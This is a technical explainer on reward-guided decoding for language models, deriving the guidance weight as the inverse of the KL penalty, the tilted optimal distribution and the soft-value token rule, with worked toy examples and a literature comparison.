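# The guidance weight in reward-guided decoding as the inverse of the KL penalty

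## Reward-guided decoding and the number that sets its strength

Reward-guided decoding steers a language model while it writes, without changing the model itself. At each step, a second component, the scorer, rates the possible next words, and the decoding program shifts the model's probabilities towards highly rated words. A single number, the guidance weight, sets the size of the shift. At zero, the language model writes as it would alone, and as the weight grows, the ratings have more influence on the text.

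*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) divides methods for steering a model toward higher reward into two groups. Some change the model's parameters, as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does. Others leave the parameters unchanged and act only while the model generates text. Reward-guided decoding belongs to the second group, and the overview *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the inference-time analogue of RLHF. A simpler method in the same group samples several complete responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the survey *Sailing by the Stars*, Wu (2025) objects that this method separates generation from evaluation, so the reward cannot influence a response until it is finished.

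Guidance lets a user change the scorer or the weight between requests without retraining. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) steered a 70-billion-parameter model with a scorer a tenth of its size. Guidance takes more compute at run time because the scorer has to run alongside the model for every token.

### How a model writes, and what a reward is

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x and the tokens already written, it computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose only "long", "fine" and "excellent" could follow "The meeting was", with logits 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Their exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1, so their probabilities are about 0.6, 0.3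 and 0.1. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a marker that ends the response. The program can use sampling, which draws the token at random according to the probabilities, or greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the constant cancels in the division. Log-probabilities differ from logits only by such a constant, so a guided decoder can adjust either one with the same result.

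A reward r is a number that rates a finished response y to a prompt x. A formula can compute it, as in an experiment where Mudgal and colleagues rewarded only length. More often it comes from a reward model, usually a language model with a new output layer that returns a single number. Developers train the reward model on pairs of responses that people have compared. Under the Bradley-Terry model of preference, a person prefers response a to response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Training adjusts the rewards to maximize the probability of the choices people made.

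A gap of 1 between two rewards therefore means a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher one, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only the gaps matter, because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change any predicted preference, as Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### The guided step

Write π₀ for the base model, the frozen language model, and yᵗ for the prefix, the first t tokens of the response. The scorer assigns a number s to the prefix with a candidate token v added at its end. The guided step is then

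log π(v | x, yᵗ) = log π₀(v | x, yᵗ) + λ · s(x, yᵗ, v) − log Z(x, yᵗ)

Here λ is the guidance weight and π is the steered policy, where a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to the next token. Z is the local normalizer, the sum of π₀ exp(λs) over all candidates. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to one.

A scorer for cheerfulness might give the three tokens above scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. With λ = 1, the step multiplies the base probabilities by exp(0), exp(0.5) and exp(1), and the products are 0.600, 0.495 and 0.272. Their sum, 1.366, is the local normalizer, and dividing each product by it gives the new probabilities. With λ = 5, the multipliers are 1, 12.2 and 148.4, and the normalizer is 19.1.

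| Next token | Score | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| long | 0 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| fine | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| excellent | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.78 |

Guidance multiplies the odds between two words by exp(λ × the gap in their scores), where λ is the guidance weight. Suppose the base model gives "excellent" odds of 1 to 6 against "long". With the same scores, "long" is still more likely at λ = 1, but its probability is close to zero at λ = 5.

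Vocabularies hold tens of thousands of tokens, so scoring each one separately would make every decoding step very slow. Decoders commonly score only the most likely candidates, a practice that *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) calls standard. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, compared 10 candidates with 40 and found little difference. *SyRuP* (2026), a decoder that helps a model follow its system prompt, likewise intervenes only among tokens that are already plausible under the base model.

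The phrase "zero guidance" can mislead, because a decoder returns the base distribution at λ = 0 only if it samples. With its weights at zero, *SyRuP* decodes greedily from the base model. In the example, greedy decoding writes "long" every time, while sampling from the base model would produce it six times in ten.

Decoders differ most in what they use for s. Khanov and colleagues apply a reward model to the unfinished text. Mudgal and colleagues train a scorer to predict the average reward the response will earn if the base model completes it. Xu and colleagues use the next-token log-probabilities of a second language model. All three fit the formula above, so a user cannot tell from the formula alone what a weight of 1 or 5 means.

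### Measuring how far the steered policy has moved

The standard measure of the distance between a steered policy and its base model is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions over the same outcomes,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the sum over outcomes y of π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The KL divergence of a steered policy from its base model is the average of log(steered probability / base probability) over outcomes drawn from the steered policy. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. If the base model answers a question "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each, and the steered policy says "yes" with probability 0.9, the divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.37 nats. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and infinite if the steered policy can produce something the base model cannot.

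KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. For the same pair, drawing the outcomes from the base model instead gives KL(π₀ ‖ π) = 0.51 nats. Unless otherwise noted, KL divergence below means KL(π ‖ π₀), with samples drawn from the steered policy π.

The formula gives 0.07 nats for the step in the table above at λ = 1 and 1.41 nats at λ = 5. At any weight, the step's KL divergence cannot exceed log(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats, its value when the decoder writes "excellent" with certainty.

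A response consists of many such steps, and the divergence of whole responses follows from the divergences of the steps. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Logarithms turn products into sums, so

log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) = Σₜ log(π(yₜ | x, yᵗ⁻¹) / π₀(yₜ | x, yᵗ⁻¹))

Now average both sides over responses that the steered policy writes. The left side becomes the KL divergence of whole responses. On the right, hold a prefix fixed and average over the next token alone: the result is the KL divergence of that single step. Averaging over prefixes then gives the chain rule,

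KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σₜ E[ KL(π(· | x, yᵗ⁻¹) ‖ π₀(· | x, yᵗ⁻¹)) ]

where the expectation E runs over the prefixes that the steered policy produces. Training code relies on the same identity. Lambert's example samples a response, adds up its per-token log-probabilities under each model and takes the difference as an estimate of the divergence.

The KL divergence of a whole response weights the divergence at each token by how often the steered policy produces the prefix before it. Suppose the steered policy raises the probability of "yes" over "no" at the first token from 0.5 to 0.9, a divergence of 0.37 nats. If it makes an equally large change to the second token only after a "yes", the total is 0.37 + 0.9 × 0.37 = 0.70 nats. If it makes the second change only after a "no", the total is 0.40 nats. An early choice therefore adds its own divergence and also changes how often later divergences occur,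 so a rule that best balances reward against KL at each token separately may not do so for the whole response.

The sum also grows with the length of the response. Khanov and colleagues let their models write up to 128 tokens. If each of those steps resembled the one in the table, the whole response would diverge from the base model by 8.7 nats at λ = 1 and 181 nats at λ = 5. Mudgal and colleagues compare policies only at divergences below 10, because policies above that show marked signs of overfitting to the reward. At a divergence of 10 nats, a response sampled from the policy is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the base model, taking the geometric mean over responses.

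### Why drift carries a price

λ has to be limited because the scores are sometimes wrong. Suppose the example had a fourth token, a stray fragment of computer code with a base probability of 0.001, and the scorer mistakenly gave it a score of 2. The fragment would appear about half a percent of the time at λ = 1 and 54% of the time at λ = 5. A large enough weight overrides the base model's low probability for a token whenever the token's score is mistakenly high. Lambert describes the same failure in models trained against a reward model, which repeat rare tokens that happen to raise the score, switch languages, or fill the text with special characters.

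Less visible errors do more harm in practice, because a reward model only approximates what people want. Khanov and colleagues' reward model picked the response that people had preferred in 74.58% of held-out pairs. Some of the remaining disagreement is surely noise in the human choices, but a decoder that weights the reward heavily also amplifies the reward model's mistakes. Researchers call the result over-optimization, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for levels off and then falls. Lambert reproduces a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues that split one set of preference data in half and fitted a reward model to each half. Training against the first model raised the scores from both for a while, but after about 150,000 samples, further gains on the first no longer carried over to the second.

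A large guidance weight can also make text less fluent. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) cites an early finding by Ziegler and colleagues that models allowed to move further from their starting point earned higher rewards but wrote less natural text. In guided decoding, Khanov and colleagues measured coherence as the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and its continuation. Coherence held up at weights of 0.5 and 1 but declined when the weight became too large.

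It is less settled whether KL divergence is a good measure of lost ability. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide the strongest evidence that it is in *RL's Razor*. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. The divergence between the original and tuned models, measured only on the new task, predicted how much ability the model lost elsewhere. A quadratic function of the divergence explained 71% of the variance in this loss for language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment.

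*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, training methods and datasets. In some cases, a larger divergence came with no greater loss. Both works used the reverse order, KL(π₀ ‖ π), and both studied models whose parameters had changed. Guidance causes no forgetting, since setting λ back to zero fully restores the original model, so these results apply to it only by analogy. The unreliable scorer and the loss of coherence are stronger reasons to limit drift during decoding.

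### Two letters for opposite things

One way to balance reward against drift from the base model is to maximize the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. The coefficient β is the amount of reward a user will give up to avoid one nat of divergence. Dividing the objective by β doesn't change which policy is best, and it gives the expected reward times 1/β, minus the divergence. The multiplier on the reward is therefore the inverse of the KL coefficient, and raising β, which lowers the multiplier, keeps the model closer to its base.

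The literature uses λ for both the guidance weight and the KL penalty. In Mudgal and colleagues' formulas, λ multiplies the reward, so λ = 10 steers the model strongly. Lambert's λ_KL multiplies the divergence, so a value of 10 keeps the output distribution very close to the base model's. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) uses the common symbol β for the KL penalty.

| Work | Symbol | What it multiplies | Guidance weight λ |
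|---|---|---|---|
| Mudgal and colleagues | λ | reward | λ |
| Khanov and colleagues | w | reward | w |
| Xu and colleagues | β | KL divergence | 1/β |
| *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* | β | KL divergence | 1/β |
| Lambert | λ_KL or β | KL divergence | 1/λ_KL or 1/β |

The entry for Khanov and colleagues applies to sampling at temperature 1. Their sampling rule divides both the base model's output and the weighted reward by the temperature, so any other temperature also sharpens or flattens the base distribution. From here on, λ multiplies the score and β is the penalty per nat of KL divergence.

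If λ = 1/β, the guidance weight λ expresses how a user trades reward against staying close to the base model. The equation holds exactly for the tilted distribution, which multiplies the base probability of each whole response by exp(λr) and renormalizes. For token-by-token decoding, it holds only if the scorer is the soft value, which is (1/λ) times the logarithm of the base model's expected exp(λr) after the prefix. Practical decoders use scorers that are easier to compute. Two open questions are how far their weights depart from 1/β and how much a larger weight increases reward, as measured by the reward model and as judged by people.

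## The best trade between reward and KL divergence is an exponential reweighting

For a fixed prompt x, a user who pays β units of reward per nat of KL divergence wants the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E_π is the average over responses y sampled from π. The probabilities here are of whole responses, not single tokens, and π can be any distribution over responses. With many prompts, the problem can be solved separately for each one, because the choice of distribution for one prompt doesn't limit the choice for another.

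The policy that maximizes J is the tilted distribution,

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses. The local normalizer of the guided step sums over next tokens, while Z(x) sums over complete responses.

### Deriving the formula

Both terms of J are averages over the responses that π writes, so they fit into one:

J(π) = E_π[r − β log(π/π₀)] = −β · E_π[log(π / (π₀ exp(r/β)))]

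The last average looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms π₀ exp(r/β) add up to Z instead of 1. By the definition of π*, each of those terms equals Z · π*. Substituting this takes log Z out of the average as a constant:

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the second term depends on π. *Direct Preference Optimization* finishes the same derivation with Gibbs' inequality, by which a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The inequality follows from log u ≤ u − 1, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = π*/π and averaging under π turns the left side into −KL(π ‖ π*), and the right side is at most zero because the probabilities in π* add up to 1. The tilted distribution is therefore the only maximizer of J, and the maximum is β log Z.

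The result needs Z to be finite, which holds whenever the reward has an upper limit. Any response with zero probability under the base model also has zero probability under π*, whatever the value of β.

### From control theory to language models

The formula is older than its use on language models. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, studied an agent that can change how a system moves from state to state, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the system's uncontrolled behaviour. He found the best action with the same step, multiplying and dividing by a normalizer. In one of his examples, a fair coin has a penalty of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best bias gives heads a probability of exp(−1)/(exp(−1) + 1) ≈ 0.27, which is the tilted formula with a reward of −1 for heads and β = 1. The total penalty, including the KL divergence, is then 0.38, against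 0.5 for leaving the coin fair and 0.69 for forcing tails every time.

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought this kind of control to neural networks that generate sequences, specifically melodies and molecules. They treated a network trained on data as the default behaviour and maximized E[r]/c − KL, so their 1/c is the guidance weight λ. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the KL penalty to the 774-million-parameter language model GPT-2, with a reward learned from human choices, and gave the optimal policy as the base model times exp(r/β).

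### A model with three responses

The rest of the comparison between decoding methods uses a toy model small enough to work out by hand. The base model's first token is A or B, each with probability 1/2. After A, it writes one of two equally likely endings, with rewards of 0 and 2. After B, the response ends with a reward of 1. The average reward is 1 after either token, but the reward is uncertain only after A.

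With β = 1, and therefore λ = 1, the formula multiplies each base probability by exp(r):

| Response | Base probability | Reward | exp(r) | Product | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, poor ending | 0.25 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.072 |
| A, good ending | 0.25 | 2 | 7.389 | 1.847 | 0.534 |
| B | 0.50 | 1 | 2.718 | 1.359 | 0.393 |

Dividing each product by their sum, Z = 3.456, gives the last column. The expected reward rises from 1 under the base model to 2 × 0.5344 + 0.3932 = 1.462.

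The KL divergence has one term for each response. The poor ending contributes 0.072 · log(0.072/0.25) = −0.090, the good ending 0.534 · log(0.534/0.25) = 0.406, and B contributes 0.393 · log(0.393/0.5) = −0.094, for a total of 0.222 nats. There is a shorter way to get the same number. The formula for π* implies log(π*/π₀) = λr − log Z, and averaging both sides under π* gives

KL(π* ‖ π₀) = λ · E_π*[r] − log Z

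which here is 1.462 − 1.240 = 0.222. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use this identity to estimate the divergence of the optimal policy before anyone has trained it. Both E_π*[r] and Z are computable from responses that the base model writes, once a reward model has scored them. (Their λ is the KL penalty, β here.)

### What it costs to miss the optimum

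Since J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*), any other policy falls short of the best attainable value by exactly

J(π*) − J(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, use this identity to turn maximizing J into a sampling problem. The closer the distribution of a decoder's responses is to π*, the higher its J. In the toy model at β = 1, the highest attainable J is log 3.456 = 1.240. Four policies compare as follows.

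| Policy | Expected reward | KL from the base model | J at β = 1 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.240 |
| Tilted with λ = 1 | 1.462 | 0.222 | 1.240 | 0 |
| Tilted with λ = 2 | 1.762 | 0.656 | 1.106 | 0.134 |
| Always the good ending | 2.000 | 1.386 | 0.614 | 0.626 |

For a user with β = 1, the base model is better than a decoder that always writes the best response, because that decoder gains one unit of reward but incurs a KL penalty of 1.386. Doubling the guidance weight from 1 to 2 is a smaller mistake, and still better than using the base model.

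The shortfall is β times KL(π ‖ π*), the average of log(π/π*) over the responses the steered policy π writes. A policy that never writes the poor ending but otherwise keeps the proportions of π* loses only 0.075, although its KL divergence in the opposite order, KL(π* ‖ π), is infinite. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, show that the order matters when a policy can't match π* exactly. Minimizing KL(π ‖ π*) concentrates the policy on the main peaks of π*, while the training loss of *Direct Preference Optimization* in effect minimizes the opposite order and can put probability between the peaks, on responses that π* makes unlikely. A decoder with an imperfect scorer can't match π* either, and at a given β its shortfall can be large only if it writes some responses many times as often as π* would.

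Trained models also get less reward than the optimal policy at the same KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal policy's reward by sampling many continuations from the base model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million training samples, their policies still earned noticeably less than this optimum, although longer training closed most of the gap. They could not make the comparison at large divergences because the estimate would have required too many samples.

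### The two extremes of β

As β grows, exp(r/β) tends to 1 for every response, so π* tends to the base model. As β falls towards zero, π* concentrates on the highest-reward responses. If a response's reward is g below the highest, the reweighting multiplies its odds against a highest-reward response by exp(−g/β), which tends to zero. Responses that tie for the highest reward keep the same odds against one another as in the base model, so in the limit π* is the base model restricted to its highest-reward responses.

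| Response | β = ∞ (λ = 0) | β = 10 (λ = 0.1) | β = 1 (λ = 1) | β = 0.2 (λ = 5) | β → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, poor ending | 0.250 | 0.226 | 0.072 | 0.00004 | 0 |
| A, good ending | 0.250 | 0.276 | 0.534 | 0.987 | 1 |
| B | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.393 | 0.013 | 0 |

Removing the penalty by setting β to exactly zero differs slightly from taking the limit as β approaches zero. At zero, any mixture of top-reward responses is optimal, however unnatural, because nothing in the objective favours the ones the base model would have written. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call the outcome distribution collapse, since the model ends up producing only a handful of responses. They distinguish this from the problem of a faulty reward, arguing that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a language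 model that produces a single sequence.

They concede that the case is weaker for tasks such as translation or summarization, where a user may want only the best output. They answer that a full distribution still helps there, because it measures the model's uncertainty and because the single most probable output is often poor. But the second reason concerns the most probable output, and a user who trusts the reward would want the output with the highest reward. The reply is therefore weakest when a user has a reliable reward and needs one answer, though few users of a learned reward are in that position.

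### β as the price of a KL budget

Instead of fixing a penalty, a user can fix a limit K on the KL divergence from the base model and maximize the expected reward among policies within that limit. The tilted distribution solves this problem too, with β set so that the divergence of π* is exactly K nats. Any other policy within the limit has a J no higher than that of π*, so it could have a higher expected reward only if its divergence were greater than K, which the limit rules out.

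In this version β is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, which is the rate at which the best attainable reward rises as the budget grows. In the toy model, a budget of 0.222 nats corresponds to β = 1, so a further 0.01 nats would raise the best reward by about 0.01. Equal increases in the budget raise the reward by less and less until the budget reaches log 4 = 1.386 nats, where the policy writes the good ending every time and a larger budget has no effect.

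Ziegler and colleagues found that models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. The optimum for a given reward and β is unique, so at least some of those runs did not reach it. In several experiments they therefore set a target divergence, 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, and adjusted β during training. After each update, the training program raised β by up to 2% if the divergence was above the target and lowered it by up to 2% if it was below. Tuning the guidance weight λ to a target divergence is easier, because a user can sample some responses, measure the divergence and change λ without retraining.

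If the budget is averaged over many prompts, the same β applies to every prompt, but the divergence varies between them. Prompts where the base model's responses differ widely in reward use more of the budget. A prompt where every response has the same reward uses none, because π* equals π₀ there.

### The base model as a prior

The tilted formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior by a likelihood and renormalizes to get a posterior. Korbak and colleagues treat the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the optimal policy at β = 1 is the base model conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

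For exp(r/β) to be a probability, the reward can't be positive. This is a mild restriction, because adding a constant to every reward leaves π* unchanged. Subtracting 2 from the toy rewards gives −2, 0 and −1, so at β = 1 the likelihoods are 0.135 for the poor ending, 1 for the good ending and 0.368 for B. We can then sample exactly from π* by drawing a response from the base model, keeping it with probability equal to its likelihood, and otherwise discarding it and drawing again. This takes 2.14 draws on average for each response kept.

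This method can require too many draws to be practical on real text. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the number of draws scales with the largest ratio of π* to π₀ over all responses, which can grow exponentially with length. Computing Z directly is no easier, because it requires a sum over all possible responses. Ziegler and colleagues' models wrote 24-token continuations from a vocabulary of 50,257, so there were about 10¹¹³ possible continuations. Guidance at every token avoids both the repeated draws and the sum.

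On the Bayesian reading, λ sets how much the evidence counts. Since exp(2r) is exp(r) multiplied by itself, λ = 2 has the same effect as observing the evidence twice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes the small-λ case, where a strong KL penalty keeps the update away from the pretrained model modest. λ has no effect when the reward is a hard rule. For example, if the reward is minus infinity for any response that contains a banned word and zero for the rest, the optimal policy drops the banned responses and keeps the others in their original proportions.

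Korbak and colleagues also connect the training objective to variational inference, a method that approximates a posterior by choosing the closest distribution from some family. Dividing the shortfall identity by β gives J(π)/β = log Z − KL(π ‖ π*). Raising J is therefore the same as moving the policy towards the posterior, which they argue explains why models trained with a KL penalty stay fluent and varied. They acknowledge that this perspective offers little guidance for choosing hyperparameters, which include β. The result also covers only an explicit penalty. Developers often stop training once the divergence reaches a threshold instead, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) expresses doubt that the formal equivalence holds in that case. Very different policies can have the same divergence, and only one of them is the tilted distribution.

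### What fixes the size of λ

Adding a constant c(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x leaves π* unchanged. This multiplies both exp(λr) and Z by exp(λc(x)), and the two factors cancel. The constant can differ between prompts, so the reward affects π* only through differences in reward between responses to the same prompt.

Only the product λr enters the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect on π* as doubling λ. We therefore can't tell from a tilted policy which reward and weight produced it. Ji and colleagues rearrange the formula as r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z, which recovers the reward only if β is known, and then only up to a constant for each prompt.

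The KL coefficient β has units of reward per nat, and λ has units of nats per unit of reward. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, which applies the same objective to human and animal planning, likewise describes the coefficient as scaling the cost of control in units of reward. Weights used with different reward models therefore aren't directly comparable. A weight of 5 can shift responses slightly with one reward model and effectively always produce the highest-reward response with another.

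*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* defines λ differently, as a multiplier on the reward weight 1/β of a model already trained with coefficient β, so λ = 2 gives the original reward a total weight of 2/β.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that a person prefers response a to response b are exp(r(a) − r(b)), so differences in reward are measured in log-odds of preference. The tilted formula multiplies the base model's odds of writing a rather than b by exp(λ(r(a) − r(b))), which is the preference odds raised to the power λ. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) presents the two formulas side by side. If people prefer a to b three times in four, the preference odds are 3 to 1, and the tilted formula multiplies the base model's odds by 3 at λ = 1, by 9 at λ = 2 and by 243 at λ = 5.

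This interpretation depends on keeping the reward model's original scale after training. Ziegler and colleagues trained on choices among four responses with a loss of the same family, but then normalized the rewards to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the base model's responses. Normalizing keeps the scale consistent across reward models but breaks the link to preference odds. For summarization, they fixed β at 0.1 on one dataset and 0.03 on another, giving weights of 10 and about 33. At a weight of 10, the exact optimum would multiply the odds of one response over another by about 22,000 if its reward were one standard deviation higher.

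Weights on normalized rewards are still not fully comparable, because reward distributions with variance 1 can have different shapes. The normalized toy rewards are −1.41, 0 and 1.41, and a weight of 1 on them gives a KL divergence of 0.40 nats. On a prompt where one response in a hundred is good and the rest are equally bad, the good response is about 10 units above the others after normalization. A weight of 1 then makes the policy write the good response 99.6% of the time, with a KL divergence of 4.56 nats. KL divergence depends only on the probabilities, so it measures how far a decoder has moved from the base model in the same units for any reward.

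## The exact token-by-token rule and the value it needs

The tilted distribution assigns a probability to each complete response, but a language model writes one token at a time. The probabilities of complete responses determine the probability of every next token, and a guided step with one particular scorer gives these next-token probabilities. The formulas below omit the prompt x because it stays fixed.

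### Summing over completions

The probability that a response from π* begins with the prefix yᵗ is the sum of π*(y) over every complete response y that begins that way. Each of those responses has base probability π₀(yᵗ) · π₀(y | yᵗ), and the first factor is common to all of them, so

π*(yᵗ) = π₀(yᵗ) · E₀[exp(λr) | yᵗ] / Z

where E₀[ · | yᵗ] is the average over the base model's own completions of the prefix. The probability of a next token v is the probability of the longer prefix divided by that of the shorter one:

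π*(v | yᵗ) = π₀(v | yᵗ) · E₀[exp(λr) | yᵗv] / E₀[exp(λr) | yᵗ]

Z cancels, and the denominator is the same for every candidate token. To sample from π*, a decoder therefore multiplies each token's base probability by the expected value of exp(λr) after that token and renormalizes. Rohatgi and colleagues prove the same identity and note that Yang and Klein observed it in 2021.

### The soft value

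The guided step adds λ times a score to the log-probabilities, so the score that reproduces this rule is

V(yᵗ) = (1/λ) · log E₀[exp(λr) | yᵗ]

This is the soft value of the prefix. With it, the rule becomes

log π*(v | yᵗ) = log π₀(v | yᵗ) + λV(yᵗv) − λV(yᵗ)

The last term is the log of the local normalizer. The weight is λ = 1/β at every step, and a decoder that samples from these probabilities draws whole responses exactly from π*.

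For a complete response, V equals the reward r. For shorter prefixes, we can find it by working backwards one token at a time. At a given prefix, treat the next token as if it were the whole response, with V(yᵗv) as its reward. This is the same problem of maximizing reward minus β times KL divergence, so its best attainable value is again β times the log of a normalizer:

V(yᵗ) = max over p of { Σᵥ p(v) V(yᵗv) − β · KL(p ‖ π₀(· | yᵗ)) } = (1/λ) · log Σᵥ π₀(v | yᵗ) exp(λV(yᵗv))

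Researchers in reinforcement learning call this a soft Bellman equation. An ordinary Bellman equation takes the maximum over the next choices. The soft version approaches the ordinary one as β falls to zero, with the maximum taken only over tokens that the base model can produce.

V(yᵗ) is therefore the maximum, over all policies, of expected reward minus KL penalty from that prefix onwards. At the empty prefix it equals β log Z, the maximum of the whole objective J. Balancing reward against divergence one token at a time can fail for a whole response, but it works with the soft value because that value already accounts for the rewards and KL penalties of later steps. Mudgal and colleagues use the average value instead and describe their token-level objective as more restrictive than the whole-response one.

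In the toy model, the reward after A is 0 or 2 with equal probability, so the soft value of A is (1/λ) log((1 + exp(2λ))/2). Response B is already complete, so its soft value is its reward, 1.

| λ | Soft value of A | Soft value of B | Probability of A | Probability of the good ending after A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.434 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 1.663 | 1 | 0.790 | 0.982 |
| 3 | 1.770 | 1 | 0.910 | 0.998 |

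At λ = 1, multiplying 0.607 by 0.881 gives 0.534 for the good ending, the same probability as reweighting whole responses. The soft value of A is above 1 because the decoder can still steer the second token. After A, the decoder gets an expected reward of 1.762 at a divergence of 0.328 nats, so the soft value is 1.762 − 0.328 = 1.434.

This calculation depends on the model choosing the ending itself. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula for V under the assumption that each choice fully determines the next state. Ordinary text generation satisfies this assumption because adding a token to a prefix has only one possible result, but a model that calls an outside tool with unpredictable answers does not. If a coin flip outside the model decided the ending after A, the decoder could not influence it, and the paper's general equations would take a plain average over the endings.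 The value of A would then be 1, and the optimal probability of A would be 0.5 at every λ.

### Other names for the same quantity

Several fields arrived at the soft value separately, and their versions differ in whether they take the logarithm and whether they divide by λ. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) calls its exponentiated form the optimal twist function. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "soft-value function" but does not divide by λ.

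| Work | Name | In terms of V | Guidance weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohatgi and colleagues | regularized value function, Q*_β | V | 1/β |
| Rohatgi and colleagues | value function, V*_tilt | exp(λV) | 1/β |
| Zhou and colleagues | optimal regularized Q function | V | 1/η |
| Zhao and colleagues | optimal twist function, ψ* | exp(λV), up to a constant factor | β |
| Madhow and colleagues | soft-value function, v | λV | 1/α |

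Q usually stands for the value of taking an action in a given state, and V for the value of the state itself. For text with a single reward at the end, the Q of adding token v to a prefix equals the V of the longer prefix.

Mixing up the conventions changes the strength of guidance. In the toy model at λ = 2, Madhow and colleagues' v is 3.325 for A and 2 for B. A decoder that multiplied these scores by λ again would output A 93% of the time instead of 79%.

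### A test for any scorer

Suppose a decoder uses some other scorer s. Write Z_s(yᵗ) for its local normalizer, the sum of π₀(v | yᵗ) exp(λs(yᵗv)) over next tokens. For a response y of T tokens, adding up the T guided steps gives

log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = λ · [s(y¹) + … + s(yᵀ)] − [log Z_s(y⁰) + … + log Z_s(yᵀ⁻¹)]

Every prefix from y¹ to yᵀ⁻¹ appears once in each bracket, first as a candidate that the scorer rated and then as the starting point of the next step. Pairing the two appearances gives

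log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = λs(y) + Σ ρ(yᵗ) − log Z_s(y⁰), where ρ(yᵗ) = λs(yᵗ) − log Z_s(yᵗ)

and the sum runs over t from 1 to T − 1. The final term is the same for every response to the prompt. The tilted distribution has log(π*/π₀) = λr − log Z, so a decoder that scores complete responses by their reward departs from it only through the residuals ρ.

A residual ρ compares the score of a prefix with the scores one token later. If it is positive, the prefix's score is too high relative to the scores of its continuations, and the decoder produces every response that passes through the prefix too often, by a relative factor of exp(ρ). If all the residuals are zero, s satisfies the soft Bellman equation, and with s = r on complete responses, s is the soft value.

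Suppose a scorer gives complete responses their reward and every unfinished prefix a score of 0. In the toy model at λ = 1, the local normalizer after A is 4.194, so the residual at A is 0 − log 4.194 = −1.434. The decoder writes A with probability 0.269, less often than the base model does, because B is complete and scores 1, while A is unfinished and scores 0.

Averaging log(π/π*) over the decoder's own responses gives its shortfall:

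J(π*) − J(π) = β · (E_π[Σ ρ(yᵗ)] + log Z − log Z_s(y⁰))

For this scorer, the shortfall is −0.386 + 1.240 − 0.620 ≈ 0.235, so J is 1.006. The base model alone gets 1.000, and the optimum is 1.240.

Some scorers have nonzero residuals and are still exact, because adding the same number to the scores of all candidates after a prefix doesn't change their probabilities. One example is the difference V(yᵗv) − V(yᵗ), which Rohatgi and colleagues call the optimal advantage. With this score, the local normalizer is always 1, so the decoder can multiply probabilities without renormalizing. The residuals cancel against the shift in the final score. Every exact scorer is the soft value plus shifts of this kind, so removing the shifts makes the residuals zero.

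In the opposite case, the scorer has no residuals but gives complete responses the wrong scores. The decoder then samples exactly from the base model tilted by s instead of r. Rohatgi and colleagues call such a scorer Bellman consistent.

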